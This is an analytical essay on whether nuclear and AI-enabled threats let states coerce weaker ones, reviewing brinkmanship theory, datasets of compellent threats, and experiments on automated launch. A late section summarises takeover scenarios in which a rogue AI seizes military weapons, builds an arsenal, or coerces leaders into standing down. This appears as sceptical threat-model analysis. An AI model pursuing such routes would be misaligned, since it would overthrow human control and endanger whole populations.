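Thomas Schelling tried to find a threat that could work even though nobody would deliberately carry it out. Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, which creates a real danger that both will fall. The danger grows until the climber who minds it more gives way.

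Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", also known as brinkmanship. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 is the standard example. The blockade made it possible that someone would open fire, and several things then went wrong that neither leader wanted. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were false warnings of missile attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proved less willing to tolerate the risk than Kennedy.

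In the rule, p is now the risk that the crisis gets out of hand, which the challenger can raise a little at a time. With D at 1,000 and V at 10, a risk of 2 per cent is enough. But the challenger runs the same risk. If it would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, its expected loss from the attempt is 20, so it should try only if the prize is worth more than 20 to it. This is why scholars describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

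Brinkmanship against a state without nuclear weapons would expose the challenger to only a small expected loss, but the challenger would struggle to find a source of risk. If the worst outcome for the challenger is a backlash equal to a loss of 200, a 2 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of only 4. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, each side could have misread the other's nuclear forces. A non-nuclear state has no nuclear missiles that could cause a false alarm or give the challenger a reason to strike first. The risk would have to come from the challenger losing control of its own weapons, or from its leader losing self-control.

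A nuclear threat made during a war against a weaker state can create a shared risk of escalation if another nuclear power is involved. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) says that Russia weakly approximated Schelling's strategy of manipulating shared risk in its war against Ukraine. But Russia was trying to deter the United States and its NATO allies from giving Ukraine more military support, so it shared that risk with other nuclear powers.

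As Pauly and McDermott explain, the political scientist Robert Powell distinguished two ways of applying nuclear pressure. In the "risk model", or brinkmanship, escalation is outside the leaders' control. In the "punishment model", leaders stay in control and can order a limited strike that hurts the other side and leaves it with more to lose. Powell thought the punishment model fitted better once both sides had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, because brinkmanship would then depend on someone eventually making the irrational decision to start an all-out war. If nobody would plausibly make that decision, he argued, there was "nothing to be left to chance".

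A threat of a limited nuclear strike is easier to believe because carrying it out is a less extreme decision, but it also frightens the target less. If a strike on one air base does damage of 30, the target should give up something worth 10 only if it thinks the chance of the strike is above a third. The consequences for the attacker probably do not shrink in proportion. The first nuclear attack since 1945 would cause an outcry even if it hit only a runway, and a strong state could hit the same runway with conventional missiles.

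Pauly and McDermott think that Powell and Schelling both left out the people who make the decisions. Unless someone has built a doomsday machine, an accident cannot start a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. They think this is why brinkmanship can work. A frightened or humiliated leader might make a choice that a calm one never would, and the opponent cannot be sure which kind of leader it is facing. This gives even a state without nuclear weapons some reason to be afraid, since leaders can lose their tempers with a weak opponent as easily as with a strong one.

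Leaders seldom use brinkmanship to make a nuclear threat more believable, and no government has tried a limited strike. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that leaders could put forces on alert or move missiles forward, but prefer to keep control of events. Among the failed threats on their list, they find serious nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–2002. In both, the target also had nuclear weapons.

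Some recent work looks to conventional forces for a usable threat instead. Powell later added a trade-off to the brinkmanship model, in which a challenger that uses more military power also raises the risk of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce even a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional operation that would succeed without causing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute over something that neither side values enough to start a nuclear war deliberately. The states may still fight over it conventionally, and that fighting creates the risk of nuclear war. A state facing a much weaker, non-nuclear opponent has the simpler option of threatening to invade.

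### When to believe a nuclear threat

Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear coercion is possible. In their reply to Trager and colleagues, they name three conditions that would make it more likely to succeed: the challenger has weak conventional forces, so the bomb is not redundant; the challenger's stakes are of the highest national importance; and its leaders do not expect a significant international backlash.

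Their example of the first two conditions is a war in which thousands of Indian troops have broken through Pakistan's defences and are marching on Islamabad. India would then have to take seriously a Pakistani threat to destroy New Delhi. But the threat would be believable because Pakistan would be trying to save itself, so the example hardly helps a would-be conqueror.

Dan Reiter, a reviewer in the roundtable, thinks the conditions are less rare than this suggests. He compares nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, useful in a few dire circumstances. He suggests the United States might make a believable threat if North Korea seized South Korean territory or Iran attacked a Gulf state. The stakes would be high, and other countries might not object much because the United States would be demanding only a return to the old borders. He also notes that George W. Bush's administration paid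 little attention to the millions of Europeans who marched against the invasion of Iraq. But marches are much easier to ignore than sanctions or the loss of allies. And the United States has the conventional forces to push back either invader, so its nuclear threat would be redundant.

An aggressor would benefit most from facing no backlash. The United States came close to that position in August 1945. It had been burning Japanese cities for months without losing an ally, so it had little reason to expect to lose one over an atomic attack. After Hiroshima, Truman publicly threatened Japan with more such attacks, and Japan had good reason to believe him. Three days later the United States bombed Nagasaki. Japan surrendered within a week, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration mattered more.

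## How often have nuclear-armed states got their way by threats?

If nuclear threats are as hard to believe as Sechser and Fuhrmann think, states with the bomb should get their way no more often than states without it. In *Standoffs* they test this on 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Each combined a demand for a material change, such as giving up land or releasing prisoners, with a threat of force, either spoken or implied by moving troops. They left out demands between states already at war. Because governments sometimes made threats jointly, the 210 threats involve 242 pairs of challenger and target. In about fifty of those pairs, the challenger had nuclear weapons.

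Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and those without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for all other pairs of challenger and target.

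Nuclear-armed states may have a lower success rate in these figures because they made different kinds of demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore used a statistical model that controls for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes, the history of conflict between the two states and whether the challenger made a show of force. In the model, acquiring nuclear weapons lowers a challenger's predicted success rate from 41 to 29 per cent, but the data are so limited that the drop could be due to chance. Against non-nuclear targets, the predicted rates are 24 per cent with nuclear weapons and 40 per cent without them. The model shows no clear disadvantage from having nuclear weapons, but no advantage either. That remained true when they measured the size of arsenals, looked only at threats since 1945, or counted as successes partial compliance and victories in which the target lost fewer than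 100 lives.

The political scientist Kyle Beardsley, reviewing the book in the roundtable by Trager and colleagues, cautions that such statistical tests are poor at proving that something has no effect. With only ten successes by nuclear-armed challengers in the data, they could easily miss a modest benefit from nuclear weapons.

Individual cases of failed threats are more persuasive than the averages. In 1956 Britain had nuclear weapons and Egypt did not, but Egypt refused to reopen the Suez Canal and Britain went to war. In 1979 China demanded that Vietnam end its occupation of Cambodia, then invaded Vietnam, but Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. Iran held the American embassy staff in Tehran from 1979 to 1981 despite American threats, although it would have lost little by releasing them. Argentina refused to leave the Falklands in 1982, even though Britain had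 sent nuclear forces to the South Atlantic (Perkovich 2017, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*).

In six of the other failures, South Africa demanded in the 1980s that neighbouring states stop helping the African National Congress, which was fighting white rule. These cases are weaker evidence because South Africa did not admit to having built nuclear weapons until 1993, so its neighbours could at most have suspected that it had them. Leaving these cases out raises the success rate for nuclear-armed challengers only slightly, to about 22 per cent.

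The successes are weak evidence too. Seven of the ten were against states without nuclear weapons, and three of those seven record the same event, the 1994 demand by the United States, Britain and France that the Bosnian Serbs pull their heavy artillery back from Sarajevo. Others include restoring Haiti's elected president in 1994 and getting the Dominican Republic to hold elections in 1961. American nuclear weapons are very unlikely to have influenced anyone's decisions in Haiti.

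### Studies that find an advantage

Beardsley and Asal (2009) reached the opposite conclusion in *Winning with the bomb*, using the International Crisis Behavior project's database of crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail over states without them, and that crises between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state were much shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. Nuclear-armed states also did better against non-nuclear opponents than against nuclear ones, as we would expect if their weapons helped them prevail.

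In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairs of opponents in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Building on the idea of brinkmanship, he argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent backs down first. The result held after he controlled for conventional strength and for how states got into crises.

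Kroenig and two colleagues then used Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014). They confirm that threats by nuclear-armed states have succeeded no more often than threats by other states. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (20 per cent) and other states in 16 of 69 (23 per cent). Most of the gap in the headline figures therefore comes from threats made before anyone had the bomb.

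But they argue that success per threat is the wrong measure. Nuclear-armed states made a compellent threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and non-nuclear states about once in every 16,000. As a result, nuclear-armed states had one success per 5,000 opportunities, and non-nuclear states had one per 69,000. All 49 threats by nuclear-armed states were against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none.

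The bomb may not be the cause of this pattern. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made 33 of the 49 threats, and all three had navies, bases and quarrels around the world. Most non-nuclear states cannot threaten anyone beyond their neighbours, so they could never have taken many of their "opportunities" to make threats. The authors reply that the same countries behave differently when they are outgunned. But only other nuclear powers could outgun a nuclear power, and most of those had large conventional forces, which are a good reason to avoid threatening them even without the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann also modelled both who makes threats and who succeeds. After adjusting for other causes of crises, they found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to issue threats.

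### Why the datasets disagree

Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, says that statistical studies of nuclear superiority have produced conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from researchers counting different things.

Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85 per cent of the crises in the International Crisis Behavior data. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country had demanded anything of the other.

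The studies also define winning differently. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition then drove its army out. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a failed threat, whereas studies based on crisis outcomes usually count it as an American win. Beardsley and Asal also count a state as winning if its opponent drops a demand, so a state can win by defending what it has. This helps explain their result, since almost everyone in the debate agrees that nuclear weapons are good for defence.

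Neither definition is obviously right for a study of domination. Sechser and Fuhrmann's is the correct one for judging whether threats work, but a weak state that defies a threat and then loses a war has still been dominated. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union failed to talk Czechoslovakia out of its political reforms, so it invaded and ended them.

Kroenig made a more damaging complaint about the threat data in an exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann on Duck of Minerva. He pointed out that in their published results, only a show of force consistently predicts success, while nuclear weapons, conventional strength and the stakes do not. In some of the models in their appendix, weaker states even appear to do better. Kroenig concluded that the coding must be biased. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that weak states make threats only when the odds are good. Another noted that Athens,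 in the ancient Greek episode Kroenig had alluded to, failed to coerce the island of Melos despite overwhelming strength and had to conquer it.

Kroenig's finding and Sechser and Fuhrmann's can both be true. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) suggests that nuclear threats may generally be poor tools because they are hard to believe, but that the size of the arsenals still matters in a crisis between two nuclear powers, where the danger of nuclear war is greater from the start. If so, Kroenig's 52 pairs are weak evidence about cases where only one side has nuclear weapons. The more recent *Threading the Needle* gives nuclear superiority a smaller role even between nuclear powers, arguing that it mainly helps a target that is losing conventionally and threatens to escalate as a last resort.

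### Most of the threats were not nuclear

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, the political scientists Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser find very few nuclear compellent threats in the datasets all these studies use, and they make this the centre of their critique. They define such a threat as a demand to change something, coupled with an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon if the target refuses. Of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states that they count in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only 6 were nuclear threats, and they found no nuclear signalling in the other 44. Nuclear threats make up 6 per cent of cases in Beardsley and Asal's study, which has 79 pairs with at least one nuclear-armed state, and 17 per cent in Kroenig's.

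The 20 per cent figure is therefore the success rate of threats by states that owned nuclear weapons, whether or not they invoked them. Sechser and Fuhrmann defend this design on the grounds that many people believe an arsenal influences every dispute its owner enters, and testing that belief requires including disputes in which nobody mentioned the weapons. Perkovich compares the non-nuclear cases to the placebo group in a drug trial. The design is a sound test of whether an arsenal helps its owner in ordinary diplomacy, and it appears not to. But the figure doesn't measure how often a target gives in when a government actually threatens to use the bomb.

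Downes and Glaser compiled their own list to answer that question. They found ten nuclear compellent threats in nine cases since 1945.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Nuclear threat | Plausible success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States: Japan | Surrender | Public warning of more atomic attacks | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union: Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Letters alluding to "rocket weapons" | No |
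| 1958 | Soviet Union: United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests; missiles in East Germany | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union: United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | About fifty nuclear tests | No |
| 1962 | United States: Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Forces on high alert | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union: China | Resume border talks | Bombers practise attacks on mock Chinese nuclear sites | No |
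| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union: China | Resume border talks | Soviet diplomats ask other governments how they would react to a strike | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States: Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Secret worldwide alert | No |
| 1973 | United States: Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Veiled warning to President Sadat | No |
| 2001–02 | India: Pakistan | Stop supporting militants; hand over suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | No |

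The list depends on judgement. Downes and Glaser left out the Korean War because none of the ways in which the United States supposedly delivered a nuclear threat to China stands up to scrutiny. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state later said that such threats had brought China to terms in 1953, but leaders' memories are a poor guide. According to Perkovich, Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an atomic threat, but he never made that threat.

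Some entries barely qualify as threats. President Nixon designed the alert of October 1969 to be visible to Moscow but not to the American public, and nobody told the Soviet leaders what he wanted from them. Downes and Glaser count the Soviet letters of 1956 as a failure, although Britain and France did withdraw from Suez and Sechser and Fuhrmann record two Soviet successes. Their reasons are that the Soviet Union could not yet hit either country with nuclear weapons, British ministers were not much worried, and nearly all historians credit American economic pressure for the withdrawal.

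Three successes in ten is more than the sceptics would expect, but the figure is very uncertain. Even if the ten threats were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 65 per cent. Reclassifying one case moves the rate by ten percentage points, and each of the three successes is disputable.

### Japan, Cuba and China

On 26 July 1945 the Allies told Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction", without saying how they would cause it. Japanese leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people on 6 August, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 35,000 more. Downes and Glaser argue that nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to force a state to act, began between the two bombings, when Truman threatened further attacks.

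Nobody in the Japanese government seems to have doubted the American threat. By the day after Hiroshima, most of the cabinet knew that other cities might be next. They were still divided about surrendering, and Emperor Hirohito had to intervene personally to settle the matter. It may be impossible to say whether the bombs or the Soviet entry into the war influenced him more. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant part, which seems fair. The case shows that nuclear compellence can work, but under conditions that no later government has faced. The two countries were already fighting a total war, the United States expected very heavy losses if it invaded Japan, there was not yet a taboo against using nuclear weapons, and the United States had just shown that it would use them.

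In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev did not expect a nuclear confrontation because he hoped to install the missiles before Washington noticed. He withdrew them because he feared that the United States was about to invade Cuba and that an invasion would lead to nuclear war. News of the high American nuclear alert reached Moscow too late to affect his decision. Kennedy also made concessions, promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Beardsley points out that if we start the story before the Soviet missiles arrived, we could equally say that the Soviet Union was the challenger and successfully coerced the United States.

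The Chinese case has the best evidence that a nuclear threat changed a government's mind. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted to restart border talks. China ignored practice runs by Soviet bombers in June, apparently because Mao Zedong thought Moscow cared little about the border. Then in August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and the CIA director leaked the news. China ordered large-scale evacuations of its cities and told residents to dig shelters. Mao remarked that a single bomb might kill all the country's leaders if they stayed together in Beijing. On 7 October China agreed to talks without preconditions.

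Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the Soviet threat was credible but call its success feeble, since China made no concessions once the talks began. Downes and Glaser answer that the threat was meant only to bring China to the table, and it did. They are right to code the case as a success, but getting China to negotiate was a very small gain for taking two nuclear-armed states to the edge of war.

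### Threats that nobody needed to make

The success rates could also be misleading because of a selection effect, as the disputes that lead to threats may not be a random sample of all disputes. For example, a nuclear-armed state and an ordinary state might each have 100 disputes with weaker neighbours. Of the nuclear-armed state's neighbours, 75 settle before it threatens anyone. The 25 that hold out are the most stubborn, and only 5 of them give in when threatened. Of the ordinary state's neighbours, 25 settle early, and 24 of the other 75 give in when threatened. A researcher who counted only threats would find success rates of 20 and 32 per cent, as in the real data. But the nuclear-armed state would have got its way in 80 disputes and the ordinary one in 49.

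Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states make harder demands than other challengers, and found the reverse. Of the nuclear-armed states' demands, 51 per cent concerned territory or a change of leadership, which governments usually care about most, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. Nuclear-armed states also did no better when the researchers analysed high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately.

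These checks do not account for every kind of selection. Beardsley notes that states choose whether to build the bomb. If ambitious states, or states that have struggled to get their way, are more likely to build it, comparing them with other states will hide any benefit. He also expects a state to demand more when its bargaining position improves. A government that would have demanded one province before it had the bomb may demand two afterwards, so it could gain twice as much while its success rate stayed the same.

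Downes and Glaser doubt that they have missed many silent concessions. A state that fears a nuclear threat has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the state can usually still give in. Few states would expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, and a major concession would be hard to miss, yet Downes and Glaser know of none. They also examine a claim by Nicholas Anderson and two colleagues that merely acquiring an arsenal wins concessions. Three of the four examples involve concessions by allies. The fourth is American recognition of communist China, which Washington had other reasons to want, such as isolating the Soviet Union.

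Some statistical evidence supports their view. Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including those in which no one had made an explicit threat. Perkovich reports that nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and other states 36 per cent. If states often gave way to nuclear powers without being threatened, the nuclear-armed states should have had a higher rate. The imaginary example above also implies that nuclear-armed states should need to make fewer threats, but neither side in the debate finds that they do.

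But a weak state may avoid starting a dispute at all. Finland took care not to offend the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and for most of that time Moscow had no need to threaten it. Nobody knows how much of this caution was due to Soviet nuclear weapons, because Finland had also fought the Soviet army twice and lost territory both times.

Downes and Glaser argue that selection also affects which threats succeed. In their account, when both sides can see a nuclear crisis coming, less committed states drop out early and those that remain are evenly matched. The size of their arsenals then no longer predicts who will win, and the outcome depends on what each side reveals about its determination during the crisis. When a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to drop out, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. Two of the four surprise threats on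 their list succeeded, compared with one of the other six. This fits the theory, but ten cases are far too few to confirm it.

### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine is the most important recent test of such threats. President Putin put Russian nuclear forces on special alert days after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. That September, as Ukrainian troops advanced, he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, warned that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, and said he was not bluffing. In November Ukraine retook Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

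Moscow saw the warning as deterrence because it now claimed the land as Russian. But Russia was demanding that Ukraine stop an offensive already under way, which is much closer to compellence, and Ukraine carried on. Russian threats had more effect on Ukraine's supporters. NATO governments sent no troops to fight and took a long time to provide some longer-range weapons, partly because they feared escalation. Downes and Glaser write that American officials came to think Russia was more likely to resort to limited nuclear use once the invasion had gone badly, and that Putin's threats reinforced this view.

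Perkovich notes that even Sechser and Fuhrmann thought Russia's earlier actions in Ukraine might be a troubling exception to their argument. A state can take land with its army while its nuclear weapons discourage others from helping the victim. *Threading the Needle* extends its theory of limited conventional operations to cases where a nuclear-armed rival might help a non-nuclear state. It adds that the attacker needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Russia had such forces in 2022, but its attempt at a quick victory failed, which gave the United States and its allies time to arm Ukraine.

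Writing in early 2024, Downes and Glaser included no Russian threat against Ukraine in their list. They thought Putin might still use a nuclear threat to demand a settlement if he were losing, and that it could win at least limited concessions because the stakes for him were so high. But Ukraine had already shown its resolve by fighting a nuclear power, and Russia would have to consider the risk of a massive conventional response from NATO or even American nuclear retaliation.

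### The missing ultimatum

Very few of these cases involve a nuclear threat against a state that faced it alone. Of the targets on Downes and Glaser's list, only Japan clearly had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed partner. France was fighting beside Britain in 1956. North Vietnam had Soviet backing, and Nixon aimed his alert at Moscow. Egypt was asking for Soviet troops when the United States warned it in 1973, and the warning was so vague that it probably did not influence Sadat.

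The historical record gives good evidence that owning nuclear weapons does not make weaker states obey, and that nuclear-armed states seldom try to use them for that purpose. But we cannot meaningfully estimate from it how often a government would succeed if it explicitly threatened an isolated opponent and was ready to carry out the threat. Argentina defied Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982, but Britain never issued a nuclear ultimatum, so we do not know how Argentina would have responded to one.

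## Would advanced AI make coercive threats easier to believe?

Weaker states have had three reasons to doubt nuclear threats. An attack would rarely get the attacker what it had demanded, it would bring a severe backlash, and the attacker could usually do without what it wanted. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI would have other means of coercion, including cyberattacks, drone forces, surveillance and influence operations (covert efforts to sway opinion in another country).

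*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its rivals easily. People who hold this view expect hacking that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that could produce weapons far faster than any rival could. But nuclear weapons were overwhelming too, and weaker states still defied the states that had them. AI would change this only if targets believed that its owner would use it over a border dispute or a trade quarrel.

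The first reason for doubt would disappear if autonomous drones could occupy territory by patrolling streets, guarding buildings and holding a border. A state could then threaten to invade without losing any soldiers. Hackers cannot hold a province, but they can steal money or secrets and close a port without damaging its cranes.

The backlash would probably also be smaller, because a government can choose how much harm to do and can often undo it. It could cut off a city's electricity for an hour, then for a day, and restore it when the other side gives in. It might deny responsibility. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it, and the attack caused far less outcry than a nuclear explosion would.

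If carrying out a threat would do the attacker little harm, the threat is easier to believe, even when the attacker could live without the prize. In the earlier example, a calm government would not accept a backlash of 200 to win something worth 10, but it might well accept a backlash of 3.

AI could also let a government threaten another country's leaders instead of the whole country. It could use surveillance to learn whom to hurt and how. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers a future in which intelligent drones can quickly hunt down anyone in the world. A president who would let the country endure a month of power cuts might give in to a threat against his own life. But if he were killed, his successor might be angrier and harder to frighten.

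Influence operations are different because they usually involve no threat. If a government persuades another country's voters that a disputed island is not worth keeping, it may get the island without coercing anyone.

Some of these advantages conflict. Coercion requires the target to know who is making the demand, so an attacker that wants to deny responsibility has to make the demand privately and hope it stays private. Cyberattacks are also hard to threaten, because describing the planned attack helps the target prevent it, but the target may not believe a threat without details. A drone force is easier to show off, since displaying it does not make it less dangerous.

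### Smaller damage, more likely to happen

Under the earlier rule, p × D > V, a target should give in when the chance of an attack times the damage exceeds the value of what it would give up. To cover a force that can also seize the prize, let q be the chance that an attack succeeds in taking it. A target that refuses then risks losing both D and the prize, so it should give in when

p × (D + q × V) > V

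The table applies this to three threats over something worth 10. The numbers are invented.

| Threat | p | D | q | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | Refuse |
| Cyberattack on the power grid | 80% | 30 | 0 | 24 | Give in |
| Occupation by drones | 80% | 5 | 90% | 11.2 | Give in |

The cyberattack does 3 per cent of the damage of the nuclear attack but is a much stronger threat, because the target expects it to happen. The drones need to do even less damage, because the target would probably lose the prize even if it resisted. Resisting them would bring damage of only 5, half the value of the prize.

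However, a small threat is easier to defend against. If the target installs enough backup generators to reduce the damage from the cyberattack from 30 to 12, its expected loss falls to 9.6, which is less than the demand of 10, so it should refuse. A country cannot protect itself from a nuclear attack so easily. Even without the generators, the target should refuse if it expects three demands of 10, because meeting them all would mean losing 30, more than the 24 it expects to lose by refusing once and for all.

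The target might also value what it must give up at far more than 10. According to Amadori and colleagues, a state with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to keep securing its preferred outcomes against all others) could use threats or force to stop every other AI programme. A government that expected this to leave it permanently subordinate might value its programme at 500, so an 80 per cent chance of losing 30 would not persuade it to stop. Graded threats therefore seem best suited to extracting a long series of modest concessions. This is not what people usually mean by world domination, though after twenty years the effect on a weak state might be similar.

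The American war on Iran in 2026 gives a little evidence about how much AI now adds to coercion. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. Iran could hardly have doubted that the United States would attack, since it was already doing so. That put p in the rule close to 1, so any failure to compel Iran must have had another cause, such as too little damage or too much at stake for its rulers. But this was an air campaign in which AI assisted human forces, so the war is weak evidence about what an autonomous army could do on the ground.

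### Can AI seize and hold power by force?

The drone occupation in the table assumes that someone can build such a force. Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, thinks this is much harder than people who worry about AI tend to assume. His paper, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, is about rogue AI systems that try to overthrow governments rather than governments that coerce each other, but many of the physical obstacles are the same.

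Steckler sees three ways an AI could take power by force. It could take control of weapons the military already has, build its own arsenal, or get the armed forces to stand down. It might do the last by threatening or persuading leaders, or by gaining control of something like the American nuclear arsenal so that fighting back seemed too risky.

The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is physically secured, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need people to switch them on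 or launch them from catapults.

The military would have to replace much of this equipment before an AI could take it over, and it replaces things slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horses obsolete in war. The nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because the AI would have to overcome so many.

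Cotra had argued the opposite four months earlier. She expects competition to force militaries to rely on AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Eventually, she argues, every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Steckler replies to this kind of argument that geopolitical pressure will not suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI, because the bureaucratic, financial and cultural obstacles are too great.

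Both could be right about different periods. Steckler's examples show that armed forces can take decades to adopt a new technology in peacetime, but they do eventually adopt it, and the American cavalry gave up its horses soon after the country went to war. His argument about many obstacles is also weaker if the obstacles are related. If five steps are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 3 per cent. But an AI that could design and run robot factories would make several of the steps much more likely at once.

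His argument is even weaker when the attacker is a government. A government can order drones, pay for them and train crews to launch them, so it does not have to steal weapons or trick anyone into building a drone factory. It also does not need to defeat the US military to coerce a small neighbour, which may have a few thousand soldiers and no air force. Steckler's remaining point is that turning a lead in AI software into an army that can hold ground would take time, because someone would have to build the machines. A rival might catch up in the meantime.

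Even a working drone army might not be enough to govern a conquered country. The United States had far more firepower than the Taliban throughout its twenty years in Afghanistan, and the Taliban returned to power anyway. An occupier also needs to know who is resisting and needs people to keep the country running. AI surveillance might help identify resisters and AI administrators might help run the country, but no one has tried this on the scale of an occupation.

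### Handing the threat to a machine

AI could also make nuclear threats more believable. A leader usually has nothing to gain by carrying out a nuclear threat after it has failed, but a computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it to weigh the costs. Giving a computer that decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

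The Soviet Union built something close to this in the Cold War. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation rather than to win concessions.

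Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation would make an aggressor's threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning in which President Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

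The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

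Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that their wording had exaggerated the contrast by stressing that a computer would have the final say. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without the sentence that said this or the matching one about Putin. The automated threat was still more believable, but its extra effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

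In October 2024 they tested all three versions on 117 members of the British parliament. On average, the MPs estimated the chance of a nuclear attack at 34 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide whether to attack and 39 per cent when a computer would. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. But MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

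So automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think an attack was more likely. The simple rule does not predict this, because it depends only on p, D and V. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, and may have worried that nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

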